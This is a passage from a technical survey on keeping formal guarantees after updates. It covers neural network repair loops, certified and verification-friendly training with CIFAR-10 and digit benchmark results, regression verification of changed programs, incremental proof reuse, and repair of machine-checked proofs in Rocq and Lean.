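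This loop may never end. For example, the small network with a = 1.6 fails for x above 0.9375. If the verifier always returns the middle of the failing range, and each repair lowers a just enough to bring the output there to 0, then the first counterexample is x = 0.96875, and the repair sets a to about 1.548. The network now fails only above 0.96875, so the next counterexample is halfway between that and 1. Each round halves the failing range without removing it, and a approaches 1.5 but never reaches it.

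If the verifier returned the worst violation, one round would solve this case, because the worst input is x = 1. A small margin also works: if each repair has to raise the output to 0.01 instead of 0, the loop ends after three repairs.

The margin helps in larger networks too, provided that every repair still satisfies all the earlier requirements and the weights stay within fixed limits. These limits bound how fast the output can change, so each repair also holds in a small area around the repaired input. A new counterexample must lie outside all of these areas, and only a finite number of them fit into a bounded input set. The loop must therefore end, either with a proof or with a repair step that finds no solution. But with many inputs, it could take far too many rounds to be practical. If the repairs do not keep the earlier requirements, fixing one counterexample can bring back another,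 and the loop can repeat without end.

Even a successful repair voids the network's other certificates, such as the aircraft network's proof about the intruder dead ahead. To avoid proving that specification again, the developers could first find a safe parameter region for it and add the region's limits to the repair calculation. If the region is a box, its limits are linear, so they suit a method like APRNN, which keeps the architecture and already solves a linear program. Any repair it found would then preserve the old guarantee. If it found none, the developers would have to look for a larger region, or repair the network without the limits and verify the other specification again.

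## Training networks so that later versions can still be verified

Safe regions and repairs protect particular specifications. Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify, which should make every later proof faster. This could save a lot of time, because networks that perform almost equally well can differ greatly in how long they take to verify.

### What makes a network slow to verify

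In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers for handwritten digits and then tried to prove that they were robust around individual images. Verification took about 50 minutes per image for a network with 99.17% accuracy and 12 seconds for one with 98.99% accuracy.

Unstable ReLUs explain much of the difference in verification time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The verifier's bounds left 121 units possibly unstable in the first classifier, which took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, and 546 in the second, which took 136 seconds. The total number of units matters much less. Of two networks with about 300 possibly unstable units each, the one with 48,064 ReLUs took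 46 seconds and the one with 500 took 312 seconds.

Margins also matter. On the faster of the two matching networks, the verifier could eliminate an average of 6.6 of the nine wrong labels, and 3.1 on the slower one. The last cause is loose bounds, which force the verifier to split the small network when the weights a and b are both 1 but not when they are both 0.7.

### Training against the worst case

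Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Training for robustness minimises the worst loss near each example:

minimise over θ: E[ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f(x′; θ), t) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, t is the correct label for x, and B(x) is the set of allowed altered versions of x, such as all images whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a fixed amount. E is the average over examples.

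The inner maximum is as hard to compute as verification, so developers approximate it. Adversarial training searches for a bad input with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the loss while keeping the input inside B(x). The attack may miss the worst input, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. Certified training uses an upper bound from a fast, incomplete verifier. If that bound is low enough, the network is provably robust around the example.

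The simplest such verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies the interval arithmetic of the earlier sections to one layer after another. If the inputs to a layer lie within a radius r of a centre c, with one entry of each per input, the results before the ReLU lie in a box with

new centre = A·c + biases

new radius = |A|·r

where A is the layer's weight matrix and |A| is the same matrix without minus signs. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval separately. For a classifier, the final intervals give the smallest possible lead of the correct label over each other label, and training computes the loss as if those were the real leads.

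In the small network, each hidden unit outputs between 0 and 1, so IBP gives y an interval with centre 1.5 − (a + b)/2 and radius (a + b)/2. The lower bound is 1.5 − a − b, so IBP can prove y ≥ 0 only if a + b ≤ 1.5, although the specification holds whenever neither a nor b exceeds 1.5.

The gap between those two conditions reduces accuracy. Suppose the training data follow 1.5 − |x| exactly, so that a = b = 1 is a perfect fit. The closest fit that IBP can prove safe is a = b = 0.75, which outputs 0.75 at x = 1 instead of 0.5. The perfect fit is also safe, but training excludes it because the IBP bound is loose.

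### Why the loosest bound often trains best

On the small network, the tighter triangle bounds would avoid this problem. On larger networks, however, training with tighter bounds has usually given worse results. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that compares certified training methods under the same conditions, attribute this to the loss changing less smoothly, and sometimes discontinuously, with the weights. For example, one common method bounds an unstable ReLU from below by a line with slope 0 or 1, depending on whether the ReLU's input range extends further below or above zero. A tiny change in a weight can switch the slope and make the bound jump, which makes it a poor guide for training. Interval bounds change more smoothly.

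IBP training also changes the network so that intervals bound its outputs closely. Researchers measure this by tightness, the size of the smallest box containing the outputs divided by the size of the interval box. With a = b = 1, the small network's output range has length 1 and the interval has length 2, so the tightness is 0.5. Setting b to 0 would raise the tightness to 1, but the output would then be wrong for every negative x.

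*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that the tightness of interval bounds falls exponentially with depth in an untrained network, and that IBP training greatly increases tightness but reduces accuracy. Widening networks improved certified results, but deepening them did not. Robustness does not generally require high tightness, so newer methods try to enforce it less strongly.

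### Mixing attacks with bounds

CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the final output. SABR runs an attack to find a bad input and then propagates intervals only from a small box near it. MTL-IBP adds the two kinds of loss:

loss = (1 − τ)·(loss under attack) + τ·(IBP loss)

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, Mao and colleagues got their best results with τ = 0.01 for small pixel changes and τ = 0.5 for larger ones.

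The losses used by SABR and MTL-IBP may miss the true worst case. The final guarantee is still sound, because a verifier proves it after training, but the verifier may have more work to do. In the small network with a = b = 1, an attack finds x = 1, and SABR might use the box from 0.8 to 1. The second unit outputs 0 throughout that box, so intervals give the exact bound of 0.5. SABR can therefore keep the perfect fit, but the verifier will have to split at x = 0 to prove it.

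Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned all four methods with the same procedure on a standard seven-layer network. The table gives their results alongside Mao and colleagues' benchmark results for ordinary and adversarial training. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness. A change of 2/255 means each colour value can move by up to two of its 255 steps. For each method, the table uses whichever of two published settings had the higher certified accuracy.

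| Training | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | not given | 91.3% | not given |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7% | about 0% | 78.7% | about 0% |
| IBP | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 80.2% | 64.4% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the newer methods are clearly better than IBP on both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, they improve standard accuracy by a few points but don't improve certified accuracy, even though IBP dates from 2018.

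The "about 0%" figure for adversarial training comes from only ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. Strong attacks failed on 72% of the test images at 2/255, so that network may well be more robust than any of the certified ones, although the verifier could not confirm this. The certified figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is usual in the field. Their results were worse when they tuned on separate data.

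In two newer methods, the network being trained (the student) also learns to imitate an adversarially trained network (the teacher). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes a student that matches the values entering the teacher's last layer. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) match the teacher's final predictions and report up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than with De Palma's kind of matching. Kaulen and colleagues did not include either method, so it is hard to say how much a teacher would add to a well-tuned SABR or MTL-IBP.

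### Accurate networks need the expensive verifier

For a team that has to re-certify every version, the cost of each proof matters as much as the certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues checked their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three verifiers of increasing cost:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP bounds | Certified by branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
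| IBP | 67.5% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 49.9% | 54.9% | 57.1% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% |

The verifier that needs the least compute finds nearly all the proofs that exist for networks trained with IBP, but almost none for those trained with MTL-IBP, whose better results depend on branch and bound. A team that releases a version every day might reasonably prefer the less accurate IBP network. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should return to verification that takes little compute instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

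### Fewer unstable units and smaller weights

Verification-friendly training aims more directly to reduce the verifier's workload. Xiao and colleagues began with sparsity, because weights equal to zero leave an exact verifier with fewer variables. They penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1 regularisation), then removed small weights, and then pruned ReLUs. The table shows the effect of adding each step for digits whose pixels could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

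| Training | Accuracy | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.17% | 19.0% | 2,970 s |
| + L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.2% | 22 s |
| + removing small weights | 98.99% | 89.1% | 12 s |
| + pruning ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.6% | 6.4 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour per image, compared with two minutes in the other rows. The time ratios are therefore rough, but the verifier proved far fewer images for the first network even with thirty times the time limit.

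Xiao and colleagues then added a penalty for each unit whose input can change sign:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

where l and u are the interval bounds on the unit's input. If the bounds have opposite signs, their product is negative and the penalty is higher. For h1 in the small network, l = −1 and u = 1, so the penalty is 0. Adding a bias of 1.5 would move the range to between 0.5 and 2.5 and lower the penalty to about −0.98. This made verification another 4 to 13 times faster, and at a pixel change of 0.1 the average fell to half a second.

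Stability also limits what a network can compute. If every unit is stable, the network is linear on the whole input set. The best linear approximation to 1.5 − |x| from −1 to 1 is y = 1, which is wrong by 0.5 at both ends and in the middle. This limit matters less around a single image, because the network may need to do little more than keep its answer the same.

Smaller weights help because the interval radius grows with |A|, but too strong a penalty on their size hurts. In Mao and colleagues' tests of IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a light L1 penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.5% to 56.0%, but one five times as strong lowered it to 54.1% and reduced standard accuracy by two points.

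*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) rewards units for staying in the same state near each training example, and reports more stable units and shorter verification times than other training methods. Verifiers can also use stability without changing the network. The method in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) finds units that become stable within a single case of the verifier's search.

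### What the next update does

Certified training makes the first version easier to verify, but fine-tuning can undo this. Suppose the small network starts at a = b = 0.75, where intervals prove the specification. Further training on the same data with an ordinary loss moves both weights back towards 1. The specification still holds, with its true margin shrinking from 0.75 to 0.5. But the interval bound falls from 0 to −0.5, so the verifier has to split again. Keeping the IBP loss during fine-tuning would hold a + b near 1.5.

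Experiments on full training runs suggest that larger networks behave the same way. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that lowering the IBP loss reduced standard accuracy, and that lowering it further reduced accuracy more. When Mao and colleagues weakened the certified part of the loss, both standard and certified accuracy improved at first, but past a certain point certified accuracy fell sharply while standard accuracy kept rising. Fine-tuning for accuracy alone would presumably tend to lower certified accuracy too. In Pham and Sun's experiments, described in the previous section, ordinary retraining lost all 50 robustness certificates on digits and photographs, though the networks were also learning new classes.

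There is little direct evidence about successive versions. *SHIELD* (2025) applies IBP over a sequence of tasks, but a second network generates separate weights for each task, so the study does not test repeated changes to one set of weights. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) transfers robustness from an older classifier to a newer one with a different architecture, then from that one to a third, and certified robustness stayed high throughout. However, those classifiers used SmoothMix, a method for probabilistic certificates based on random noise, so the result may not carry over to IBP and branch and bound. No published study seems to follow one network through a long series of certified updates and measure its accuracy, its certificates and the time each proof takes.

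Such a study would need to track individual certificates as well as the total. Mao and colleagues certified six CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, each trained by a different method. Certification succeeded for all six on 43% of the test images and failed for all six on 24%, so the result depended on the network for the remaining third. Successive versions of one network would probably agree more, but a new version could still lose the guarantee on some images while matching the old one's certified accuracy.

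Repeating the whole process takes a long time, mainly because of verification. On one GPU, Mao and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train a CIFAR-10 network for perturbations of up to 2/255 with IBP and 10 hours with MTL-IBP. Verifying the networks on the 10,000 test images took about 36 and 75 hours, respectively. When Kaulen and colleagues cut their verification time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the total time for their MTL-IBP networks fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the ranking of the best settings did not change.

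Tuning could take even more computing time, since Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials for each method and perturbation size. At 10 hours each, that would be 3,000 hours for one version. A team might be able to reuse its settings for the next version, and certified fine-tuning might skip the long opening phase in which training gradually increases the allowed pixel change. Both savings are plausible, but someone would have to test whether they last over many updates.

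### Whether the accuracy loss is acceptable

Certified training makes networks less accurate. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP lowers standard accuracy from 91.3% to 79.9%, so the network makes more than twice as many mistakes on unaltered photographs. At 8/255, it misclassifies almost half of them. Developers update a network to improve it, and few would accept a loss larger than the gains from several updates.

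Some of that loss comes from making the network robust, which a developer may want anyway. Adversarial training alone lowers accuracy by 2.6 points at 2/255 and 12.6 at 8/255. But making the robustness provable with MTL-IBP lowers it by roughly another 9 and 25 points, so most of the objection still applies to photographs.

The loss is much smaller on easier tasks. For digits with pixel changes of up to 0.1, MTL-IBP reached 99.2% standard accuracy, against 99.5% for ordinary training, and certified 98.4% of the images. The size of the change also matters. In *Veriphi* (2026), a small study, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 94% verified accuracy for changes of up to 0.001, about a quarter of one colour step. The study's IBP network had almost none. This probably reflects how it was trained, since any image certified at 2/255 is also certified at smaller changes.

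Better verifiers may reduce the need for special training. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports 61.5% verified accuracy on a small CIFAR-10 network trained without limits on how sharply its outputs can change. That figure applies when the combined size of all pixel changes is limited, rather than the size of each change, so it cannot be compared with the table above.

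Small controllers may lose the least accuracy when trained to be verifiable. Limiting the small network's inputs to the range from 0 to 1 makes the interval bound exact, because h2 always outputs 0 there. Training could therefore divide the range at x = 0, apply IBP to each half and keep the perfect fit of a = b = 1. This is practical for a controller with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five. It is impractical for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs, because dividing each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

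Researchers have begun to combine branch and bound with certified training for controllers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, cites such work on Lyapunov-stable control, which proves that a system settles at its target. The aircraft networks also give some reason for optimism, since Pham and Sun's retraining kept every proof about the intruder dead ahead and produced networks no less accurate than those from ordinary retraining. But their method did not use IBP, and ordinary retraining had already kept most of those proofs, so a harder specification might reduce accuracy.

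## Re-verifying conventional software after a change

A learned component usually runs inside ordinary code. In the aircraft system described earlier, code chooses which of the 45 networks to run and picks the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers also change this kind of code, and their changes are often wrong. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes et al., 2026) cites a finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of post-release fixes to major operating systems were incorrect.

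Engineers usually check a changed program by running the old tests on the new version. In regression verification, they instead try to prove that the two versions agree on every input. The term comes from Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman, whose proof rules appear in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures* (2008). The old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, but the new version must also reproduce the old one's bugs. If engineers had already proved the old version correct, a proof of agreement extends that result to the new one.

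### Comparing two recursive functions

Here are two versions of a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

f(n) = 0 if n ≤ 0, otherwise n + f(n−1)

g(n) = 0 if n ≤ 0, otherwise g(n−1) + n

A verifier cannot compare them by following the recursion, because n has no upper limit. Godlin and Strichman replace the recursive calls in both versions with the same unknown function U. The verifier knows only one thing about U, which is that equal inputs give equal outputs. The two bodies become:

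f: 0 if n ≤ 0, otherwise n + U(n−1)

g: 0 if n ≤ 0, otherwise U(n−1) + n

Neither body contains recursion now, so a solver can compare them for every n and every U. If n ≤ 0, both return 0. Otherwise they add the same two numbers in a different order. The bodies therefore agree, so by the rule f and g agree.

Using the same U in both bodies assumes that the recursive calls agree. Induction on the depth of the recursion justifies this assumption without circularity. If a run makes no recursive call, the comparison of the bodies covers it directly. In a deeper run, the inner calls are shallower, so the previous steps have already shown that they agree. They therefore behave like a single function U, and the comparison covers this run too. For example, f(1) = g(1) because f(0) = g(0), and f(2) = g(2) because f(1) = g(1).

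### Why both versions have to stop

The induction starts from the innermost call, so it covers only runs that have one. Suppose an engineer adds a line to g that calls g(n+1) and ignores the result. With U in place of the recursive calls, this line has no effect on the output, and the two bodies still agree. But g now never returns, because g(1) calls g(2), which calls g(3), and so on.

The rule correctly establishes partial equivalence, which means that the two versions return the same result whenever both terminate. The faulty g never terminates, so this holds whatever the other version returns, and the proof is worthless.

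Godlin and Strichman give another rule for termination. It requires the two versions to be partially equivalent and to make matching calls under the same conditions, with the same arguments. The original f and g both make their call when n > 0, and both pass n−1. The extra call to g(n+1) has no match in f, so the faulty version does not satisfy the rule. If two versions do satisfy it, each terminates exactly when the other does, and the engineer does not need to prove that either terminates.

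Software that controls a vehicle is meant to run indefinitely, so partial equivalence would guarantee nothing about its main loop. A third rule can prove that equal sequences of inputs to such programs produce equal sequences of outputs. It requires matching procedures to return the same values, read the same number of inputs, and make their calls and outputs in the same order.

### From functions to programs that contain a network

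*Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls* (Sayedoff and Strichman, 2022) describes how a tool called RVT extends the method to whole programs. RVT turns loops into recursive functions and starts with the functions that call no others. Once it has proved two versions of a function equivalent, it replaces calls to either with calls to the same unknown function, then moves up to the callers. Each check therefore involves only two function bodies, however large the program is.

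The same replacement works for a neural network. If engineers rewrite the code around the aircraft networks but leave the weights alone, both versions of the code call the same networks. A verifier can treat each network as an unknown function and ignore its 300 ReLUs. Suppose the edit changes how the code finds the lowest of the five scores. The solver then has to prove only that both searches choose the same advisory for any five numbers, including ties. (This assumes that the software running the network always returns the same output for the same input.)

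After fine-tuning, one unknown function can no longer represent both networks, because they may return different scores for the same input. Differential verification can bound the difference, but the bound is rarely zero. The proof about the code may still hold if it relied only on the network's specification. Suppose some code takes the square root of the small network's output y. Proving that this never fails requires only y ≥ 0. The network still meets that specification if fine-tuning raises *a* to 1.2, so the code needs no new proof, but if *a* rises to 1.6, the network violates the specification and the proof no longer applies.

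### When the recursive calls do not match

Replacing calls with U works well when both versions make their recursive calls with the same arguments. Sayedoff and Strichman give an example where it fails, using two functions that compute Fibonacci numbers. For n = 4, one version calls itself with 3 and 2, and the other with 2 and 1. The solver treats U(3) as an arbitrary number, and the other version has no matching call, so the proof fails although the functions are equivalent. If the tool first expands the call with n−1 in the first version, both versions make calls with n−2 and n−3, and the proof succeeds. Sayedoff and Strichman automated the search for such expansions. Sometimes none exists, as when one version sums a list from the front and the other from the back.

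Programmers often rewrite a recursive sum to carry a running total s:

p(n, s) = s if n ≤ 0, otherwise p(n−1, n+s)

The call p(n, 0) gives the same result as f(n), but the two functions do not even take the same number of arguments. Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, handle this example by looking for a relation that holds at every step of the recursion, which here is

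f(n) + s = p(n, s)

Setting s to 0 gives the result Felsing and colleagues want. Their tool uses a solver to find the relation, which took about three seconds. The solver does not need to derive that both functions compute n(n+1)/2. Felsing and colleagues argue that the effort depends mainly on how much the versions differ, and much less on how large or complicated they are.

Their proof treats the variables as mathematical integers. If the functions added floating-point numbers, rounding could make the totals differ, because f would start with the last item and p with the first.

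### Proving that an edit adds no new failures

Most edits are supposed to change what a program does, so a proof of equivalence would fail even for a good one. Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Assertion Checking*, set a weaker goal. Programs can contain assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a given point, such as that a memory address is valid. The new version must not violate an assertion on any input where the old version satisfied them all. Their tool, part of Microsoft's SymDiff, combines the two versions into one program, gives both the same input and tries to prove that

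old version passes → new version passes

They demonstrate this on a function that copies text into a buffer. The buggy version reads the next character before checking whether there is room for it, and the fix swaps the two steps. To prove the fixed version safe on its own, an engineer would have to describe the size of each buffer, how those sizes relate to the function's arguments, and where the pointers can be during the loop. The relative proof needs none of this, since it shows that every memory address the fixed version uses is also used by the buggy one. Checking in the other direction produces a counterexample, because when the size is 0, the buggy version reads a character and the fixed version does not.

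The relative proof does not rule out faults that both versions share. Both versions end by writing a zero to mark the end of the text. If the destination has no room at all, that write is an error, but the comparison does not report it because the old version made the same write.

This weakness matters less for re-certification. If engineers have already proved that the old version never violates an assertion, a relative proof gives the new version the same guarantee on inputs where both terminate. The new version could still fail on an input where either version loops forever.

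*Verification Modulo Versions*, by Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, uses the old version of a program to reduce false alarms in the new one. Suppose a function calls `lookup` and uses the result without checking whether it is empty. A verifier without access to the code of `lookup` will raise an alarm. The old version could be safe only if `lookup` never returned an empty result there, so the tool infers that condition and assumes it when checking the new version. This removes the old alarm, while an unchecked result from some other function still raises one. The tool can also infer conditions sufficient to make the old version safe. If the new version still raises an alarm under those conditions, it may need stronger assumptions about its environment than the old one did, which could be a regression.

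Neither kind of condition proves that `lookup` behaves as assumed. The method suits a team that trusts the old version, perhaps after years of use, and wants to know what an edit has made worse.

### Contracts written by language models

Charalambous and colleagues compare versions only on the results that other code uses. In their example, a function called `shrink` should trim both the width and the height of a box by 2, but the old version forgets the height. The fixed version returns a different box, so the two versions are not equivalent. But the function that calls `shrink` reads only the width, so the comparison ignores the difference in height.

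The tool uses a contract, a statement of what a function requires and what it guarantees in return. Here the contract guarantees that the new width is the old width minus 2 and leaves the height open. The check has two steps:

1. A verifier proves that the old function always satisfies the contract.
2. The verifier replaces the old function with the contract and proves that the new function gives the same width as every result the contract allows.

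The old function's results are all among those the contract allows, so the new function must agree with the old one on the width.

A language model writes the contract. A bad contract wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, because the verifier rejects any contract that the old function violates. Every function trivially satisfies a contract whose requirements can never be met, so the tool reports such cases as inconclusive.

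On EqBench-C, a collection of program pairs labelled as equivalent or different, the tool produced no false proofs among the pairs it decided. It also found nine pairs that the collection wrongly labels as equivalent. In another test, Charalambous and colleagues asked three language models to strengthen contracts that were already sufficient for the caller. The result was equivalent to the original in 18 of 20, 13 of 15 and 14 of 18 comparable cases, so stopping early had made almost no difference to the contracts' strength.

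The method does not detect an edit that makes a function run forever, a gap that Charalambous and colleagues leave to future work.

### Keeping results from the previous analysis

Other tools verify the new version against its specification again but save time by reusing results from the previous run. The simplest result to reuse is the list of facts that the verifier needed to track. Many verifiers begin by ignoring most of the program's variables and start tracking another fact each time this causes a false alarm. To check that a device driver releases a lock before it finishes, for example, a verifier might end up tracking only whether the driver holds the lock and whether an error flag is set.

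Beyer, Löwe and colleagues call this list the precision in *Precision Reuse for Efficient Regression Verification* (2013). They store it with one version and start from it when verifying the next. As with IVAN's search trees, an outdated list can slow the verifier but cannot make it accept a false specification, because the verifier recomputes where each fact holds. Reusing the list saves at most the time the verifier would have spent finding it.

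With trace abstraction, a verifier can keep some of the conclusions as well. Heizmann, Hoenicke and Podelski (2009) treat each path through a program as a sequence of statements. Their verifier builds automata, simple machines that recognise patterns in such sequences, to match paths that can never run. For example, no program can set x to 0 and then, without changing x, enter a branch that requires x > 5. *Incremental Verification Using Trace Abstraction* (Rothenberg, Dietsch and Heizmann, 2018) reuses these automata after the program changes. A sequence of statements that could not run in the old program cannot run in the new one either, so the verifier needs new arguments only for those paths to an error that the old automata do not match.

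The largest test here comes from *Efficient Summary Reuse for Software Regression Verification*, which keeps summaries of what procedures and loops do and reuses them after a change. On 3,675 revisions of 488 Linux device drivers, all from industrial code, this cut analysis time by 84% to 93%. There still seems to be no comparable test for fine-tuned networks.

*Difference Verification with Conditions* (Beyer, Jakobs and Lemberger, 2020) presents a method that works even when a project has no saved results. The method first analyses the change and then uses an existing verifier, so a team can adopt it at any time and with any verification technique.

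More recently, *Learning to Formulate* (2026) applied reuse to AI infrastructure code that an automated system keeps optimising. Its method keeps the certificates for unchanged parts of the program, and can reuse an earlier solver result if the formula, specification and solver settings all match. In a test on 16 controlled revisions, including three with deliberately inserted faults, keeping these certificates gave the same verdicts as full verification in all 192 comparisons. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the experiment replayed a fixed series of revisions and did not count the time needed to generate and compile the code.

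Certificates are only part of the evidence that a safety-critical system is safe. Engineers often write an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence such as proofs and test results to claims about safety. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes how to find the parts of an assurance case that still hold after a change. The analysis first identifies which evidence still supports its claims, then works upwards to the claims that depend on those. After fine-tuning, engineers would need to recheck the old robustness proofs, but perhaps not an unrelated hardware test.

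### Checking every change at Facebook and Amazon

Infer, a tool that Facebook uses to find crashes and memory leaks, analyses each code change when a developer submits it for review and comments on the lines that may cause problems. When Facebook released Infer as open source, it reported that developers were fixing about 80% of the issues the tool raised.

Infer is fast enough for this because it works out functions' contracts automatically and stores them, as the engineer Dulma Churchill explained at the @Scale conference. Older tools either needed people to write the contracts and took hours to analyse a whole program, or ran quickly but found only trivial errors. The 80% figure shows that Infer's reports were useful, but it doesn't show that Infer caught every bug, so a change that Infer doesn't flag is not guaranteed to be free of them.

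Amazon's s2n library, which implements the TLS protocol that encrypts most web traffic, is an example that uses proofs. Part of its code computes HMAC, a short tag that shows whether anyone has tampered with a message. Galois, a formal verification company, proved that this code matches a much shorter mathematical description written in Cryptol, a language for specifying cryptography. According to *Proving Amazon's s2n Correct*, this reduced reasoning about 103 lines of code to reasoning about 3 lines of Cryptol.

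The proofs run again after every change to the code. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill report in *Formal Methods at Scale* that such proofs need careful initial design but can often pass again without anyone editing them, which they consider necessary for use in production. The engineers reuse the specification and the proof instructions, and the software redoes the proof. They can do this because the 3-line specification can stay the same when a programmer rearranges the 103 lines of code.

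Dodds and colleagues also write that incorrect code cannot enter production. This is true only of the properties and code that the proofs cover. Galois takes a more modest view in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022), which describes formal verification as one tool among several and notes that the systems around the verified code keep changing too. "Often" is also hard to interpret without a figure for how many changes needed someone to repair a proof. (Proofs written by hand in a proof assistant tend to need more repair, which the next two sections cover.)

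### Why reuse is easier for code than for weights

Trostanetski, Grumberg and Kroening (2017) observe in *Modular Demand-Driven Analysis of Semantic Difference for Program Versions* that changes to code are often small and local. If an engineer edits one function out of a thousand, the text of the other 999 stays the same. Contracts also limit how far the edit's effects can spread. If the edited function still meets its contract, proofs about the functions that call it remain valid.

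Some edits cross these boundaries. Even a one-line change to a data structure that every function uses can invalidate most of the old proofs.

A weight update is usually more like this second kind of edit. Training tends to change weights throughout the network, and hidden units have no written contracts. In the small network, h1 affects the output for every positive input, so changing its weight affects the output for all of those inputs. Larger networks have many such units feeding into one another.

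Old conclusions about code also stay valid longer than those about networks, because a statement that sets x to 0 means the same thing in every version that contains it. Rothenberg and colleagues can therefore reuse an old argument that a path is impossible, whereas fine-tuning can invalidate a network verifier's learned conflicts.

The layer sets that Cheng and Yan record are the closest things to contracts inside a network. But these sets come from the old weights rather than from a decision about what a layer should do, so even a good update may push a layer's values outside them.

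Developers can create boundaries by changing only the last layer or by dividing a task among several networks. The 45 aircraft networks each have their own weights, so retraining the one that gave a wrong advisory doesn't affect the proofs about the other 44. If a single network handled all 45 situations, the same fix could invalidate every proof.

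## Repairing machine-checked proofs by transforming them

Solvers find most of the proofs in the previous section automatically. When a program is too complicated for that, engineers write the proofs by hand in a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean. They have verified compilers, file systems and operating-system kernels this way. But a small edit to a program can break many of these proofs. Ringer (2021), in *Proof Repair*, points out that ordinary proof automation uses only the current version of a program, so after an edit it has to search from scratch. Proof repair tools also use information about what changed to fix the broken proofs.

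### Scripts, terms and the kernel

Rocq builds every list from two constructors: nil, the empty list, and cons, which puts one element in front of another list. If x ++ y means x followed by y, a simple lemma about lists is

x ++ nil = x

The proof is by induction. The lemma holds for the empty list, and if it holds for a list l, it also holds for l with an element a in front. In Rocq, an engineer could write:

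```
induction x as [| a l IH].
- auto.
- simpl. rewrite IH. auto.
```

Each instruction is a tactic, a command that searches for part of a proof, and the whole sequence is a proof script. The first tactic splits the problem into two cases and sets the names used in the second, where IH is the assumption that l ++ nil = l. Computing both sides proves the case for the empty list. For the longer list, the script simplifies the equation, then uses IH to replace l ++ nil with l.

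Rocq compiles the script into a proof term, which spells out every step. Here the term applies the induction principle for lists to a proof for nil and to a function that turns a proof for l into a proof for the longer list. The small trusted kernel then checks that the term proves the lemma. A faulty tactic or repair tool may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false lemma.

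### How harmless edits break a proof

Other proofs refer to this lemma by its standard library name, `app_nil_r`. If someone renames it, every script containing `rewrite app_nil_r` fails, although search and replace would fix them all.

Reordering the constructors causes more trouble. If the definition of lists puts cons first, the induction tactic also puts that case first. The script then applies its three names to the empty-list case, which has nothing to name, and its two remaining lines are in the wrong order.

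Changing the data type can invalidate a theorem's statement as well as its proof. Suppose the engineer replaces lists with vectors, whose type includes their length. If x has length n, then x ++ nil has length n + 0. Rocq cannot reduce n + 0 to n by computation alone, so it rejects the equation x ++ nil = x.

In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) measured this brittleness in Lean. They made 458 rewritten versions of small programs, used Lean to prove that each one behaved like the original, and then rechecked the old proofs unchanged. When they moved a function's body into a helper function, only about 2% of the handwritten proofs still passed. Nearly all the handwritten proofs began by unfolding the function's definition, which now contained only a call to the helper.

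Most of the failures were easy to fix. Adding the helper's name to one tactic repaired 51 of the 54 handwritten proofs on which Mandiga and Li tried it. Proofs by language models specialised in theorem proving broke less often, but this fix worked on only 58 of 85. However, the programs with handwritten proofs were typically one line long, and the edits were mechanical. Real changes to large programs are usually harder to handle.

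### Learning a patch from one example

PUMPKIN PATCH, a tool that Ringer and colleagues introduced in 2018, asks the engineer to repair one proof and then extracts a patch for others that broke for the same reason. Suppose a library contains this theorem:

if n ≤ m and m ≤ p, then n ≤ p + 1

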